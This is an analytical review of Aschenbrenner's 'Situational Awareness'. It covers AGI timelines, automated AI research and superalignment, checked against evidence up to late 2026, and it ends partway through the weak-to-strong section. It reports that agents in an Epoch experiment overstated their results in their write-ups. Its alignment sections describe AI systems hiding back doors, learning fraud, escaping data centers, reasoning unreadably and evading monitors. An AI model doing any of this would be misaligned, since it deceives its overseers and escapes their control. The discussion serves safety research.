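# Leopold Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness: the intelligence explosion, superalignment and the government project

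## What does Situational Awareness argue, and how does it reach AGI by 2027?

*Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead* is a 165-page series of essays about where artificial intelligence is heading and what the United States should do about it. Leopold Aschenbrenner published it on June 4, 2024. He had been an early member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to reliably steer AI systems much smarter than the people supervising them. By his own account, retold in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a long review of his forecasts, OpenAI dismissed him that spring after he shared a memo about security with its board. He said he wrote the series because virtually nobody was taking account of what was coming.

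Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that by 2027, labs could plausibly build AI that does the whole job of an AI researcher or engineer. He calls such a system artificial general intelligence (AGI) and expects it to handle basically any job that a person can do remotely. Labs would then put vast numbers of these systems to work on AI research. This would cause an intelligence explosion, in which AI advances from human level to superintelligence (systems vastly smarter than humans) within about a year. Researchers would have to learn to control the new systems during that same year. Because superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, he expects some form of US government project by 2027 or 2028.

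In *AI Timelines and National Security*, a critique that the legal and security publication Lawfare ran in August 2024, Trent Kannegieter pointed out that the policy advice would change if AGI arrived even ten years later than 2027. The delay would leave time for safety research and diplomacy, and it would weaken the case for desperate measures such as nationalizing the labs.

Aschenbrenner also has a financial stake in the thesis through an AI-focused hedge fund he named Situational Awareness. The fund lost 65% after fees in the third quarter of 2026, when its bets on AI stocks, made with borrowed money, went wrong, but it was still up 88.5% for the year through September, according to Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*. Because he profits when other investors adopt his view of AI, readers have good reason to check his arithmetic.

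### Counting the orders of magnitude

The first essay, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, measures AI progress in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a tenfold increase, and half an OOM is about threefold. Physical compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, had grown by roughly 0.5 OOMs a year for a decade and a half. Algorithms had also improved. If a better method reaches the same performance with a tenth of the operations, Aschenbrenner counts it as one more OOM, the same as a tenfold increase in hardware. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by these efficiency gains, so the OOMs from each can be added together.

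Aschenbrenner first does the count for the four years between two OpenAI language models, GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-4 (2023), and then extends it to the end of 2027.

| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 3.5 to 4 OOMs | 2 to 3 OOMs |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 to 2 OOMs | 1 to 3 OOMs, best guess 2 |
| Effective compute | 4.5 to 6 OOMs | 3 to 6 OOMs, best guess 5 |
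| Unhobbling | From text predictor to chatbot | From chatbot to agent |

The forecast for physical compute depends on spending. A computing cluster costing tens of billions of dollars would supply 2 OOMs over GPT-4, and Aschenbrenner considers one very likely by the end of 2027. A cluster of $100 billion or more would supply close to 3, which he considers plausible. For algorithms, he relies on the record in image recognition, where researchers cut the compute needed for a given performance by about 0.5 OOMs a year from 2012 to 2021. The research group Epoch AI found a similar rate for language models, with wider error bars. Prices also suggest that algorithms became more efficient, since GPT-4 cost about as much to use at its release as GPT-3 had at its own, despite being far more capable.

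The headline figure of five OOMs, a 100,000-fold increase, is a little higher than the trends behind it imply. Hardware and algorithms each add half an OOM a year, which makes four OOMs in four years. Reaching five requires one of them to improve faster than its trend, for instance through the $100 billion cluster. If GPT-4 took three months to train, a lab with 100,000 times the effective compute could train an equivalent model in about a minute.

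Aschenbrenner leaves unhobbling out of the sum because he found it hard to express in the same unit. Unhobbling is his term for removing limits that keep a model from using abilities it already has. For example, early language models had to answer hard mathematics problems immediately, which a person would also do badly, until researchers began prompting them to reason step by step. Other examples are tools such as a web browser, longer working memory, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training reinforces what they rate well. The gains can be large. On a set of tasks that METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, uses to test independent work, the bare GPT-4 model succeeded 5% of the time. The version that OpenAI released reached 20%, and better training and tools had brought the same underlying model to nearly 40% by mid-2024.

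*Situational Awareness* argues that three further changes would turn the chatbot into a coworker. A model would need to absorb the background that a new employee picks up in the first month, operate a computer as people do, and think for much longer. Aschenbrenner estimated that GPT-4 could make coherent use of hundreds of tokens (words or pieces of words) on a problem, equivalent to a few minutes of human thought, whereas millions of tokens would correspond to months. He cited research on the board game Hex, where 1.2 OOMs more computing during play could replace 1 OOM of training. If language models behaved similarly, 4 OOMs more thinking would match the effect of about 3 OOMs more training, very roughly the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

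In an addendum, Aschenbrenner explains why he puts so much probability on this decade. Nobody knows how much effective compute AGI requires, so he spreads his uncertainty over orders of magnitude of compute instead of over years. The world is passing through these orders of magnitude unusually fast, about ten in the 2020s by his estimate, because spending is rising from a very low base and chipmakers are still specializing their hardware for AI. Neither trend can last long, and a trillion-dollar cluster is near the limit of what an economy can pay for. If AGI has not arrived by the early 2030s, his reasoning implies that it could be a long way off.

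### From preschooler to high-schooler

OOMs measure what goes into a model, not what it can do. To argue that more OOMs will lead to a machine that can do a researcher's job, the essay compares models to children at different stages of school. It puts GPT-2 roughly at the level of a preschooler, GPT-3 at that of an elementary school pupil and GPT-4 at that of a smart high-schooler. Aschenbrenner expects the next four years to add roughly as many OOMs as the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He concludes that they should bring another jump of the same size, from a high-schooler to something that can outperform people with PhDs.

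Researchers had established that models improve predictably as effective compute grows, and Aschenbrenner cites such trends for both predicting text and solving coding problems. But these trends don't show when a model could replace an AI researcher. The essay estimates that point only by comparing models with people of different ages. This comparison assumes that each order of magnitude of effective compute raises a model's ability by an equal step on the human scale, and that a model that matches people of a certain age on exams also matches them at work. Aschenbrenner concedes that comparing AI with human intelligence is "difficult and flawed", but still relies on it.

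Kannegieter criticized the comparison between models and high-schoolers. Competent high-schoolers can drive and can serve customers without causing a scandal, and nobody expects them to invent court cases for a legal brief. Models in 2024 failed in these areas but could easily write a grocery list in iambic pentameter, which suggests that their abilities cannot be ranked on a human scale. Fabricated facts were the most serious weakness for Aschenbrenner's argument, since an automated researcher that builds on its own errors would soon produce worthless work. The series mentions hallucination once in 165 pages. Kannegieter also argued that language models could only match patterns, not reason, and cited GPT-4's failure to multiply long numbers as evidence that it had never learned the underlying rule.

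Later measurements support the first assumption more than the second. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 1,324 test results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale. Their method gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty. A model scores 50% when the two are equal, and its score rises along an S-shaped curve as capability increases relative to difficulty. On this scale, capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, as counting OOMs requires. The scale also predicts fairly well how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time a human would need. However, it does not show which score corresponds to a competent employee, and Ho and colleagues caution that benchmarks often lack realism and cover only part of economically useful work. Kannegieter's point about uneven abilities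 therefore still applies, but the claim that these models cannot reason has not held up in the two years since.

### Running out of data

Aschenbrenner considered the limited supply of training text the most serious weak point in his argument. Meta's Llama 3 had trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a dump of much of the internet, has only about 30 trillion tokens without duplicates, and much of that is spam. Repeating the same text brings almost no further benefit after about 16 passes. He wrote that without a new approach, progress would level off however much money the labs spent, and he saw "a very real chance" of this.

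Aschenbrenner expected the labs to overcome the shortage of training data, partly because insiders were confident and partly because of an analogy with how people learn. A language model in training skims a mathematics textbook once, while a student reads a few pages, discusses them, tries the exercises, fails and tries again. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, first imitated human games and then learned by playing millions of games against itself, but language models had completed only the imitation stage.

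Kannegieter replied that this expressed faith in a solution without offering one. A game of Go has a clear winner, which gives a model a signal to learn from, but most real tasks have no such signal. Artificial training data has to resemble the real world, and it is unclear how a lab would check that without the real data it lacks. Copyright suits might stop labs from using text they already relied on, and model-written text was polluting the internet. Much expertise has also never been written down, including the kind that AI research depends on.

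Later developments favoured Aschenbrenner. Later in 2024 OpenAI released o1, an early reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Labs produce such models largely with reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's capabilities index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. It links the change to reasoning models and to the labs' growing focus on reinforcement learning. Ho and colleagues had found nearly the same break with an earlier version of the data, though their method also wrongly detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that contained none.

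Kannegieter's remark about Go still has some value. Reinforcement learning is easiest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and the benchmarks behind these indices lean towards such subjects. The labs got past the shortage of text, but that doesn't show how far the same method will work on tasks that nobody can grade automatically, which make up much of a researcher's job.

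### The count against later evidence

Aschenbrenner started from Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-4 took between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Labs rarely publish such numbers for their own models, but on December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. That ceiling is only 0.4 to 1.1 orders of magnitude (OOMs) above the estimate for GPT-4. At half an OOM a year, training compute should have grown by almost 1.9 OOMs between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and the disclosure.

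The figure covers reinforcement learning as well as the first stage of training, so reinforcement learning does not account for the missing operations. But the figure describes only most Claude models, and Vladimir Nesov, commenting on LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), noted that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more. Other labs may differ too. Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, its co-founder Sam McCandlish said, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

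Spending, meanwhile, has grown about as the series expected. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That is a ninetyfold rise, or almost 2 OOMs, though Anthropic was a young company starting from a low base. The typical training run has grown far less than the budget, presumably because much of the rest goes to experiments and serving paying customers.

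Algorithms appear to have made up the difference. Ho and colleagues estimated their contribution with the equation *C = k* log *F + b*, where *C* is a model's capability, *F* its training compute and *b* the quality of its algorithms. They compared models of different sizes within the same Llama family, where the algorithms stay fixed, and found an average *k* of 0.168. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives about six, so each year a lab needs about a sixth of the compute it needed the year before to reach the same capability. That is a gain of 0.8 OOMs a year, compared with 0.5 in Aschenbrenner's series.

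The next table scales the series' forecast to December 2026, assuming steady growth from March 2023 to the end of 2027. It also extends the sixfold rate over the same months.

| | Forecast, scaled to December 2026 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 1.6 to 2.4 OOMs | At most 0.4 to 1.1 for most 2026 Claude models |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.6 OOMs | 2.9 OOMs |
| Effective compute | About 4 OOMs | 3.3 to 4.0 OOMs |

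So Aschenbrenner got the total roughly right but the mix wrong, at least for Anthropic. Even this agreement is uncertain, because estimates of yearly efficiency gains range from none to fiftyfold, depending mostly on which Llama family is used to estimate *k*. The two efficiency figures also measure somewhat different things. Aschenbrenner's 0.5 covers only better base models, whereas a benchmark score rises with any improvement, including training a model to reason. Part of the extra 0.3 OOMs a year is therefore probably unhobbling, which he left out of the sum.

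The same paper supports a check that does not depend on Anthropic's disclosure. With *k* at 0.168, one OOM of compute adds 0.39 units of capability, and the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year. That equals about 1.4 OOMs of effective compute a year, unhobbling included, while the five-OOM forecast needs only a little over one. The paper's results also imply that physical compute in the industry's leading models kept growing by roughly 0.6 OOMs a year up to 2025, so the hardware shortfall may reflect Anthropic more than the field. The conclusion that algorithms have mattered more than the series assumed looks solid, and Aschenbrenner had already called them "dramatically underrated".

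### Five forecasts

The series also contains predictions about the world outside the training run, and several are definite enough to score.

| Forecast of June 2024 | Due | Score in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models master GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions | Within a model generation or two | Met |
| A lab has a cluster costing tens of billions of dollars | End of 2027 | Undecided, on course |
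| AI agents work like remote colleagues | End of 2027 | Undecided |
| The economic value that models generate grows tenfold every year or two | Continuous | Undecided |
| US electricity production grows by tens of percent | End of the decade | Undecided |

When Aschenbrenner wrote, the best model scored about 60% on GPQA, and specialists in the relevant field scored about 80%. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* records that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had reached 94.3% by May 2026. This is his clearest success, though GPQA consists of exam questions with known answers.

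Anthropic's spending of $40 billion a year supports the cluster forecast but doesn't quite confirm it, because that sum covers all of the company's computing, at every location. Spending is even weaker evidence for the forecast about the value that models generate. Josh You estimates that compute spending grows fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, close to the slow end of the predicted range. These figures measure costs, though, and the forecast is about how much the models are worth to their users.

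Data centers drew 22% more power from the grid in 2025, manufacturers of large gas turbines had sold out through 2027, and developers were planning more than 250 gigawatts of new gas capacity in the United States. This fits Aschenbrenner's claim that power would limit the buildout. But his forecast was for the country's total electricity, and data centers use a small part of that, so their use can grow quickly while the total grows slowly.

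The forecast about agents is nearly the same as the forecast of AGI, and its deadline is a year away. Reasoning models already do much of the long thinking that Aschenbrenner called for in 2024. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues extrapolated the trend in task length and expected that by October 2028 models would complete tasks that take a person about 17 weeks, with a range from under 3 weeks to 30. Aschenbrenner wanted his remote worker to handle projects lasting weeks some ten months before that. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems that have begun to automate more of the process of building their successors, and the company now tracks how much of its research and development AI performs. Aschenbrenner's definition of AGI requires a system that can do the whole job of AI research.

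## Would automated AI research lead to superintelligence within about a year?

In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, the second essay of the series, Aschenbrenner argues that a lab needs to automate only AI research to set off an intelligence explosion. Progress in robotics or biology depends on machines and laboratories, but AI researchers do their work on a computer. They read papers, think of ideas, write code to test them, interpret the results and start again. Many of the last decade's advances were also simple. The residual connection, one of the most important, adds a layer's input to its output. And because researchers know their own job so well, they are well placed to train models to do it.

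### A hundred million researchers

Aschenbrenner estimates how many automated researchers the world's AI chips could run in 2027 by converting the chips into human thinking time. He expects "10s of millions" of graphics processors (GPUs), counted in units of Nvidia's A100 chip, and his result implies about 30 million. Each costs about $1 an hour. At $0.03 per thousand tokens, the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, a dollar buys 33,000 tokens:

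30 million GPUs × $1 per GPU-hour × 33,000 tokens per dollar ≈ 1 trillion tokens an hour

A person who thinks at 100 tokens a minute gets through 6,000 an hour, so a trillion tokens an hour is about 170 million human equivalents. Aschenbrenner rounds this to 200 million, then halves it to 100 million to leave half the GPUs free for experiments.

The result depends mostly on two assumptions. Aschenbrenner assumes that a model able to do research will cost no more per token than GPT-4 Turbo did, and that 100 tokens from such a model achieve as much as a minute of a researcher's thought. An agent that explores many dead ends would need far more tokens. But his argument can hold even if these assumptions are far off. If automated researchers used a thousand times as many tokens as he assumes, the same GPUs would still run 100,000 of them, compared with the few hundred researchers he counts at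 a leading lab.

A lab could also run fewer copies at higher speed. Aschenbrenner uses an estimate by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt that one model running *k*² times faster can replace *k*³ parallel copies. He starts from copies that think five times as fast as a person, sets *k* to 5, and arrives at about a million researchers working at 100 times human speed. He seems to count the starting speed twice, though the corrected number of researchers is still very large. If each copy works at five times human speed, a hundred million human equivalents are 20 million copies, and dividing by *k*³, or 125, leaves 160,000.

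### From a millionfold to tenfold

Going from a few hundred researchers to 100 million multiplies research effort by several hundred thousand, which Aschenbrenner rounds to a million. He assumes progress would be only ten times faster. Human researchers improve algorithms by about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, so a tenfold speed-up would bring 5 orders of magnitude in one year. That is about the size of the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, but it would start from systems already as good as the best AI researchers.

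This already assumes steeply diminishing returns, since ten is the sixth root of a million. If the same rule held at every scale, ten times as many researchers would make progress about 1.5 times faster, and doubling a lab's staff would add 12%. With a hundredth of the automated researchers, progress would still be 4.6 times faster. But the rule might not hold. Once a lab has run out of computing power for experiments, it gains nothing by adding researchers, and that could happen well before progress is ten times faster.

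### Scarce computing power for experiments

Automating researchers doesn't create more chips for their experiments. Aschenbrenner considers this limit on compute the most important bottleneck, and he credits the best version of the objection to his friend James Bradbury. Tens of thousands of academics study machine learning, yet perhaps a thousand people inside the labs produce most of the progress at the frontier. Bradbury thinks this is because academics lack the compute to contribute. If he is right, 100 million automated researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips would have the same problem.

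Aschenbrenner replies that only a few thousand academics are as good as the labs' researchers, and that until recently most of them did not work on language models. He adds that academics can't see what the labs have learned privately, so they often work on the wrong problems. He also cites a rumour that Google DeepMind had far more compute for experiments than OpenAI but didn't improve its algorithms much faster. His replies weaken the comparison with academia, but a rumour about two labs is thin evidence that compute matters little.

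Aschenbrenner lists ways to get the tenfold speed-up from the same chips. Researchers test most ideas on small models and extrapolate. The original Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed only eight GPUs for a few days. After the five OOMs he expects by the end of 2027, a model like GPT-4 would count as "small", and a lab could train 100,000 of them in a year. Colleagues at AI labs agreed with him that most projects could cut their compute by a factor of three to ten by avoiding bugs and running only the most informative experiments. Automated researchers could also learn to predict results, as senior researchers often do when an intern proposes an experiment. Full-scale training runs still take months, but a lab could give up one of its five OOMs to finish each run in days.

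Small experiments help only if their results carry over to large models. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest article for Epoch AI's newsletter, Josephson (2025), working with a team at the University of Chicago, sorted past improvements into those that help models of any size and those that help only large ones. On a small version of GPT-2, with 165 million parameters, three improvements of the first kind together had the same effect as 3.5 times more compute. The largest advances, above all the Transformer itself, were worth a 10- to 50-fold increase in compute, or more, but only at large scale. Josephson estimates that advances that depend on scale account for perhaps 99% of the total gain.

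Tom Davidson, who has modelled the economics of an intelligence explosion, objected that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. He added that algorithms had kept improving although few labs could afford frontier-scale runs. Josephson replied that the experiments labs now call small use dozens or hundreds of top-end chips, enough to show which ideas will work at scale. His reply supports Aschenbrenner's case, because the automated researchers Aschenbrenner describes would have models like GPT-4 for their small experiments. But nobody knows whether the next advance as important as the Transformer would show its value in a model of that size. Josephson's team also tested only one small model and left out reinforcement learning, where labs often run many experiments on smaller models.

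### Tasks that resist automation

Economists' standard objection to predictions of sudden growth from automation is that the tasks people still do limit the speedup. If machines take over 70% of a job and people need as long as before for the other 30%, the job gets done at most 3.3 times faster, however fast the machines are. Aschenbrenner accepts this model but expects AI research to be fully automatable eventually. He thinks AI systems will write code better than the best engineers while they still have blind spots elsewhere. Removing those blind spots could take a couple of years, he thinks, and he gives a slower schedule for that case.

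| Period | Work that AI can do | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2026/27 | Nearly an engineer's job, with blind spots elsewhere | 1.5 to 2 times |
| 2027/28 | Over 90% of a researcher's job | Over 3 times |
| 2028/29 | The whole job | Over 10 times, leading to superintelligence |

Algorithms must also have enough room left to improve. A gain of 25 orders of magnitude in algorithmic efficiency over GPT-4 is impossible, because a lab would need only a handful of arithmetic operations to train an equivalent model. A gain of five would repeat the progress of the last decade. Aschenbrenner sees plenty of waste left to remove. People learn from a tiny fraction of the data that models need, and Llama 3 uses as much computation to predict the word "and" as to predict the answer to a hard question. These comparisons suggest that large savings exist, but they don't show how hard they are to find.

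### When ideas get harder to find

Each improvement in algorithms tends to take more research than the last, so automated researchers might only keep progress at its old pace, or speed it up briefly before it stalls. Aschenbrenner answers with a rough test of returns to research. At 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, algorithms become 100 times more efficient in four years. He estimates that the number of relevant researchers at a leading lab grew about tenfold over such a period, from tens to hundreds.

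If AI systems do the research, making algorithms 100 times more efficient lets the same chips run 100 times as many automated researchers. The next hundredfold gain requires only ten times as many researchers as the last one did. Each round therefore produces more researchers than the next one needs, so progress keeps accelerating.

This test's weakness is that it attributes the whole gain to researchers, although their compute for experiments also grew. Suppose that experiment compute rose a hundredfold in those four years, matching training compute's growth of half an OOM a year, and that researchers and compute count equally. Total research input then grew by the geometric mean of 10 and 100, or about 32 times. With a fixed stock of chips, a hundred times as many researchers would raise the input only tenfold, less than the 32 times needed for the next hundredfold gain, so progress would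 slow.

The result reverses if better algorithms also cut the compute needed for every experiment by a factor of 100, because the input then rises a hundredfold. Experiments need less compute when researchers can test an idea on a model that has become easier to train, but not when the idea shows its value only in the largest runs. The test of returns therefore depends on the same unknown as Josephson's study.

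Aschenbrenner also argues that even if progress can't sustain itself, going from hundreds of researchers to hundreds of millions would be a large enough one-time boost that it could bring several orders of magnitude of progress before diminishing returns slowed it down. He compares this to a country that raises its spending on science from 1% to 20% of GDP. Growth would eventually return to its old rate, but only after decades of faster growth.

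*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, contains a more careful version of the test that holds hardware constant. The efficiency of training language models had doubled about every 8 months (95% interval 5 to 14), not counting improvements made after training, such as better prompting. The cost efficiency of running models had doubled every 3.6 months, partly because of cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. Forethought settles on a doubling time of 6 months for both, or 0.6 OOMs a year.

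Forethought finds that the number of researchers probably grew more slowly than efficiency did. In its model, automated research would then overcome diminishing returns and could produce far more advanced systems within months. Forethought discusses scarce compute and slow training runs as separate obstacles, and expects better algorithms to ease both. But it also measures research effort by counting people, so its measure has the same gap as Aschenbrenner's.

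### How far automation had come by late 2026

The best evidence on how much AI already speeds up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

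The public part of the case relies on Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Using the 1.9 estimate, that would mean AI alone made scores rise about 1.7 times as fast as before.

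Reasoning models are another possible explanation. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI progress had sped up in data going back to 2023, apparently because reasoning models improve two to three times as fast as other models. But reasoning models first appeared in late 2024, so METR's baseline already includes about a year of them. They can't easily explain a further speed-up after October 2025, though METR thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to that speed-up at first.

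Outsiders cannot fully check METR's judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. However, Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, the part that bears most directly on the dispute over experiment compute. The result still surprised some experts, including the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

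Anthropic had been more cautious in August, when it said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same document.

The labs' use of AI agents has grown much faster than their progress. Aschenbrenner collected figures on this in a letter to his fund's investors dated November 24, 2026. *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (晓静, 2026), an account of the letter published by the Chinese outlet Tencent Technology, reports that agents at Anthropic work about 19 hours for every hour a human researcher works. Engineers there ship over 45 times as much code as in 2024. Under the sixth-root rule, twenty times the working hours would make progress 1.65 times as fast, close to the 1.7 derived from METR's estimates. The match may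 be a coincidence, since an hour of an agent's work is not equivalent to an hour of a researcher's.

In one test of a whole research project, AI agents fell well short of human researchers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that asked models to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In the human researchers' technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, though they already knew of the technique and still did not fully solve the task.

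One technique is a small sample, but practice inside AI companies supports the same conclusion. The *Technical primer* that the UK government's AI Security Institute published on November 30, 2026 reports that agents at these companies write code and run experiments, while people still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

All this fits the first row of Aschenbrenner's slower schedule in both the size of the speed-up and the kind of work AI does. The second row requires AI to take over more than 90% of a researcher's job, including much of the judgement that people still supply.

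### Forecasts for 2027 and beyond

Aschenbrenner expects that to happen soon. 晓静 reports that in his November letter he estimates algorithmic progress at two to three times its former speed and overall AI progress at 1.5 to 2 times. He forecasts that 2027 will bring two to six years of progress at the 2024 pace, with a median of about three. Dina's headline quotes him as forecasting "full-on superintelligence in 2028". A threefold pace in 2027 would fit the second row of the slower schedule, and superintelligence in 2028 would match the faster version of his 2024 forecast. The letter relies partly on METR's assessment, so it adds little independent evidence, and Aschenbrenner's fund stands to gain if investors believe it.

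Others, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, have moved towards his view. Earlier in 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was probably at least most of a decade away. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Two weeks later, Patel hosted a discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil traces their disagreement to the software-only singularity, the idea that AI systems could use a fixed pool of compute and data so much more efficiently that they make perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil considers the evidence too weak for high confidence and gives such a singularity a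 10–20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%.

Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that labs will fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence by the end of 2027, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

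## Can alignment be solved during the intelligence explosion?

If superintelligence arrives in 2027 or 2028, researchers have only a year or two to learn how to control it. Aschenbrenner worked on this problem at OpenAI for a year, and in *IIIc. Superalignment*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he calls it unsolved but solvable. He uses "alignment" to mean the technical ability to make a system follow instructions and respect basic limits, such as not lying, breaking the law or copying itself onto outside computers. He treats the choice of values to give a system as a separate question.

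### Why human feedback stops working

RLHF works only if the people who rate a model's outputs can tell good behaviour from bad. Aschenbrenner imagines an AI system that writes a million lines of code in a programming language it invented. A human rater could not tell whether the code contained a hidden back door, so training on the ratings could not discourage back doors. This problem had begun to appear by 2024, when labs were already paying expert software engineers to rate ChatGPT's code.

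Reinforcement learning on long tasks makes the problem more dangerous. Suppose a lab trains a model by trial and error to run a business and make money. Fraud sometimes makes money, so training will reinforce it unless supervisors can follow the model's actions well enough to penalize it. Aschenbrenner thinks superhuman systems might turn out harmless by default, but he considers the stakes too high to count on that.

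### Why speed makes it worse

When progress is slow, researchers can see where a method fails, correct it and try again. An intelligence explosion would take them from systems on which RLHF works to systems on which it fails in perhaps less than a year. Failures would also become more dangerous, so the first serious one could be a catastrophe. An early failure might be a chatbot that says something offensive, while a later one might be a system that escapes its data center and breaks into military networks.

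The systems would also become less familiar. After a decade's worth of research in one year, earlier AI systems would have designed the architectures and training methods, and nobody would know how safe those designs were. Models that reason in written English let people look for signs of deception. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to reason in a more efficient way, probably through internal states that people can't read.

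Aschenbrenner imagines a lab that catches its model misbehaving in a test and adjusts the training until the behaviour disappears. The automated researchers report that the alignment metrics look good, but nobody at the lab fully trusts them or understands why the fix worked. China has just stolen the model and is close behind, so the lab's leaders have almost no time to decide whether to go on.

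### The two-stage plan

Aschenbrenner expects people to start by aligning only the somewhat-superhuman systems that begin the intelligence explosion. He doesn't expect them to align superintelligence directly. By the time these early systems matched people at the hardest parts of a researcher's job, they would already be better than people at programming and mathematics, but they would still be built much like today's models. He compares supervising them to a smart high-schooler supervising someone with a PhD, and supervising true superintelligence to a first-grader doing the same.

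He lists several research bets for closing the smaller gap and is frank about their limits.

| Research bet | How it would help | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation is easier than generation | An expert can judge in hours a paper that took months to write | GPT-3 could not reliably detect bad behaviour by GPT-4 |
| AI-assisted oversight | An AI assistant points a reviewer to one suspicious line in a million | It may not help a reviewer who lacks the concepts, like a physicist who knows only Newton and has to check quantum mechanics |
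| Generalization from easy to hard cases | A model that learns honesty on questions people can check stays honest on the rest | Researchers cannot yet predict when this will work |
| Interpretability | Researchers detect deception in a model's internal states or written reasoning | The written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer |
| Adversarial testing | Researchers plant a flaw in a model and see whether safety training removes it | Some planted flaws have survived safety training |

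Aschenbrenner is especially hopeful about generalization. For example, models trained on ratings of English answers also tend to behave well in French. Within interpretability, he expects more from a simple "AI lie detector" than from attempts to reverse-engineer a whole network, which he compares to reverse-engineering the human brain.

The second stage begins once people trust the somewhat-superhuman systems. Labs would put millions of them to work on aligning the next generation, using a large share of their compute if necessary. Aschenbrenner wants extremely high confidence in the methods before each further order of magnitude of progress.

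Because some of this work will fail, he also wants outer defences, such as isolated computing clusters, AIs that monitor other AIs, and limits on dangerous knowledge and risky training methods. He expects a true superintelligence to get around almost any of them, but they would leave more room for error in the meantime.

Aschenbrenner thinks the first stage has a reasonable chance of mostly working, but the second frightens him. In a footnote he calls muddling through "in some sense a terrible plan", though perhaps the only one. He estimated that perhaps a few dozen serious researchers were working on the problem, and he wrote that no lab had shown much willingness to make large sacrifices for safety. The plan would require such a sacrifice, because a lab would have to divert compute from capabilities at the height of a race.

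### Weak supervisors and strong students

Aschenbrenner helped to start the research on generalization. He was a co-author of Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, which came out of OpenAI's Superalignment team. No superhuman model existed for people to supervise, so the team had a small model supervise a large one. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. Then they trained the large model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling for its performance. The main measure is the performance gap recovered:

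PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor's score)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that merely copied its supervisor's mistakes would have a PGR of zero.

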